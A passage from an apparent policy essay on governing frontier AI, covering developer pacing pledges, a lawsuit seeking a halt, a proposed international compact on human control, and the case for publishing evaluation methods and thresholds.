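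Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones. OpenAI has been less specific so far. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports government evaluations before deployment. It also supports combining collective action by developers with government incentives to keep safety in step with capability. OpenAI promises detailed proposals on pacing soon.

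Other people want a halt whether or not a model has failed a test. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in November, asking a California court to order one. A halt would work even if the tests are bad. But its supporters would still have to decide what evidence could end it, and a state court is poorly placed to keep checking for it. A halt limited to American companies would also give developers elsewhere time to catch up.

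That last problem also affects pauses, and is one reason to seek an international agreement. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement would reach nearly all the leading developers. But it would need the consent of governments that disagree about most other AI policy. Governments can easily sign up to a principle such as "human control" because it doesn't commit them to a particular test or threshold.

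Britain lacks the legal power to obtain access to models or stop a dangerous one, and it needs stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026) by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. AISI has produced much of the best public evidence on hacking, yet its access to models depends largely on developers' cooperation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law.

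### Published rules or secret ones

All these proposals need criteria, and the White House has so far not disclosed its own. The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions, because both developers and attackers could exploit them if they leaked.

The need to keep test questions private is a poor argument for hiding methods and results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes its methods and every result but keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. Its entry for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, gives a 6.2% chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past the model's safeguards against biological misuse. Other researchers can dispute that figure, or the method behind it, without seeing any dangerous questions.

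Governments could likewise publish most of the details of a review, including the kind of ability that triggers it, how long it can last, who makes the decision and how a developer can appeal. They could also publish the rules for choosing trusted partners, as a policy memo summarised in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* recommends for Executive Order 14409. Publishing this information seems unlikely to help someone attack a power grid.

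Publishing a threshold invites some gaming, since a developer might keep a model just below it or rush out a release before a stricter version takes effect. New test questions and evaluators with access to training records would catch some of this. But officials can also game a secret threshold by adjusting it to suit a company they favour.

Some evidence will have to stay classified, such as intelligence about what a foreign hacking group is planning. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farms near a naval site. The appeals court ruled that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it, but not to see the classified material. A developer with the same right in June 2026 could have answered the Amazon findings in front of a judge. Officials could have kept their intelligence sources secret, but they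 would have had to explain why a demonstration justified taking Fable 5 off the market when Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce it.
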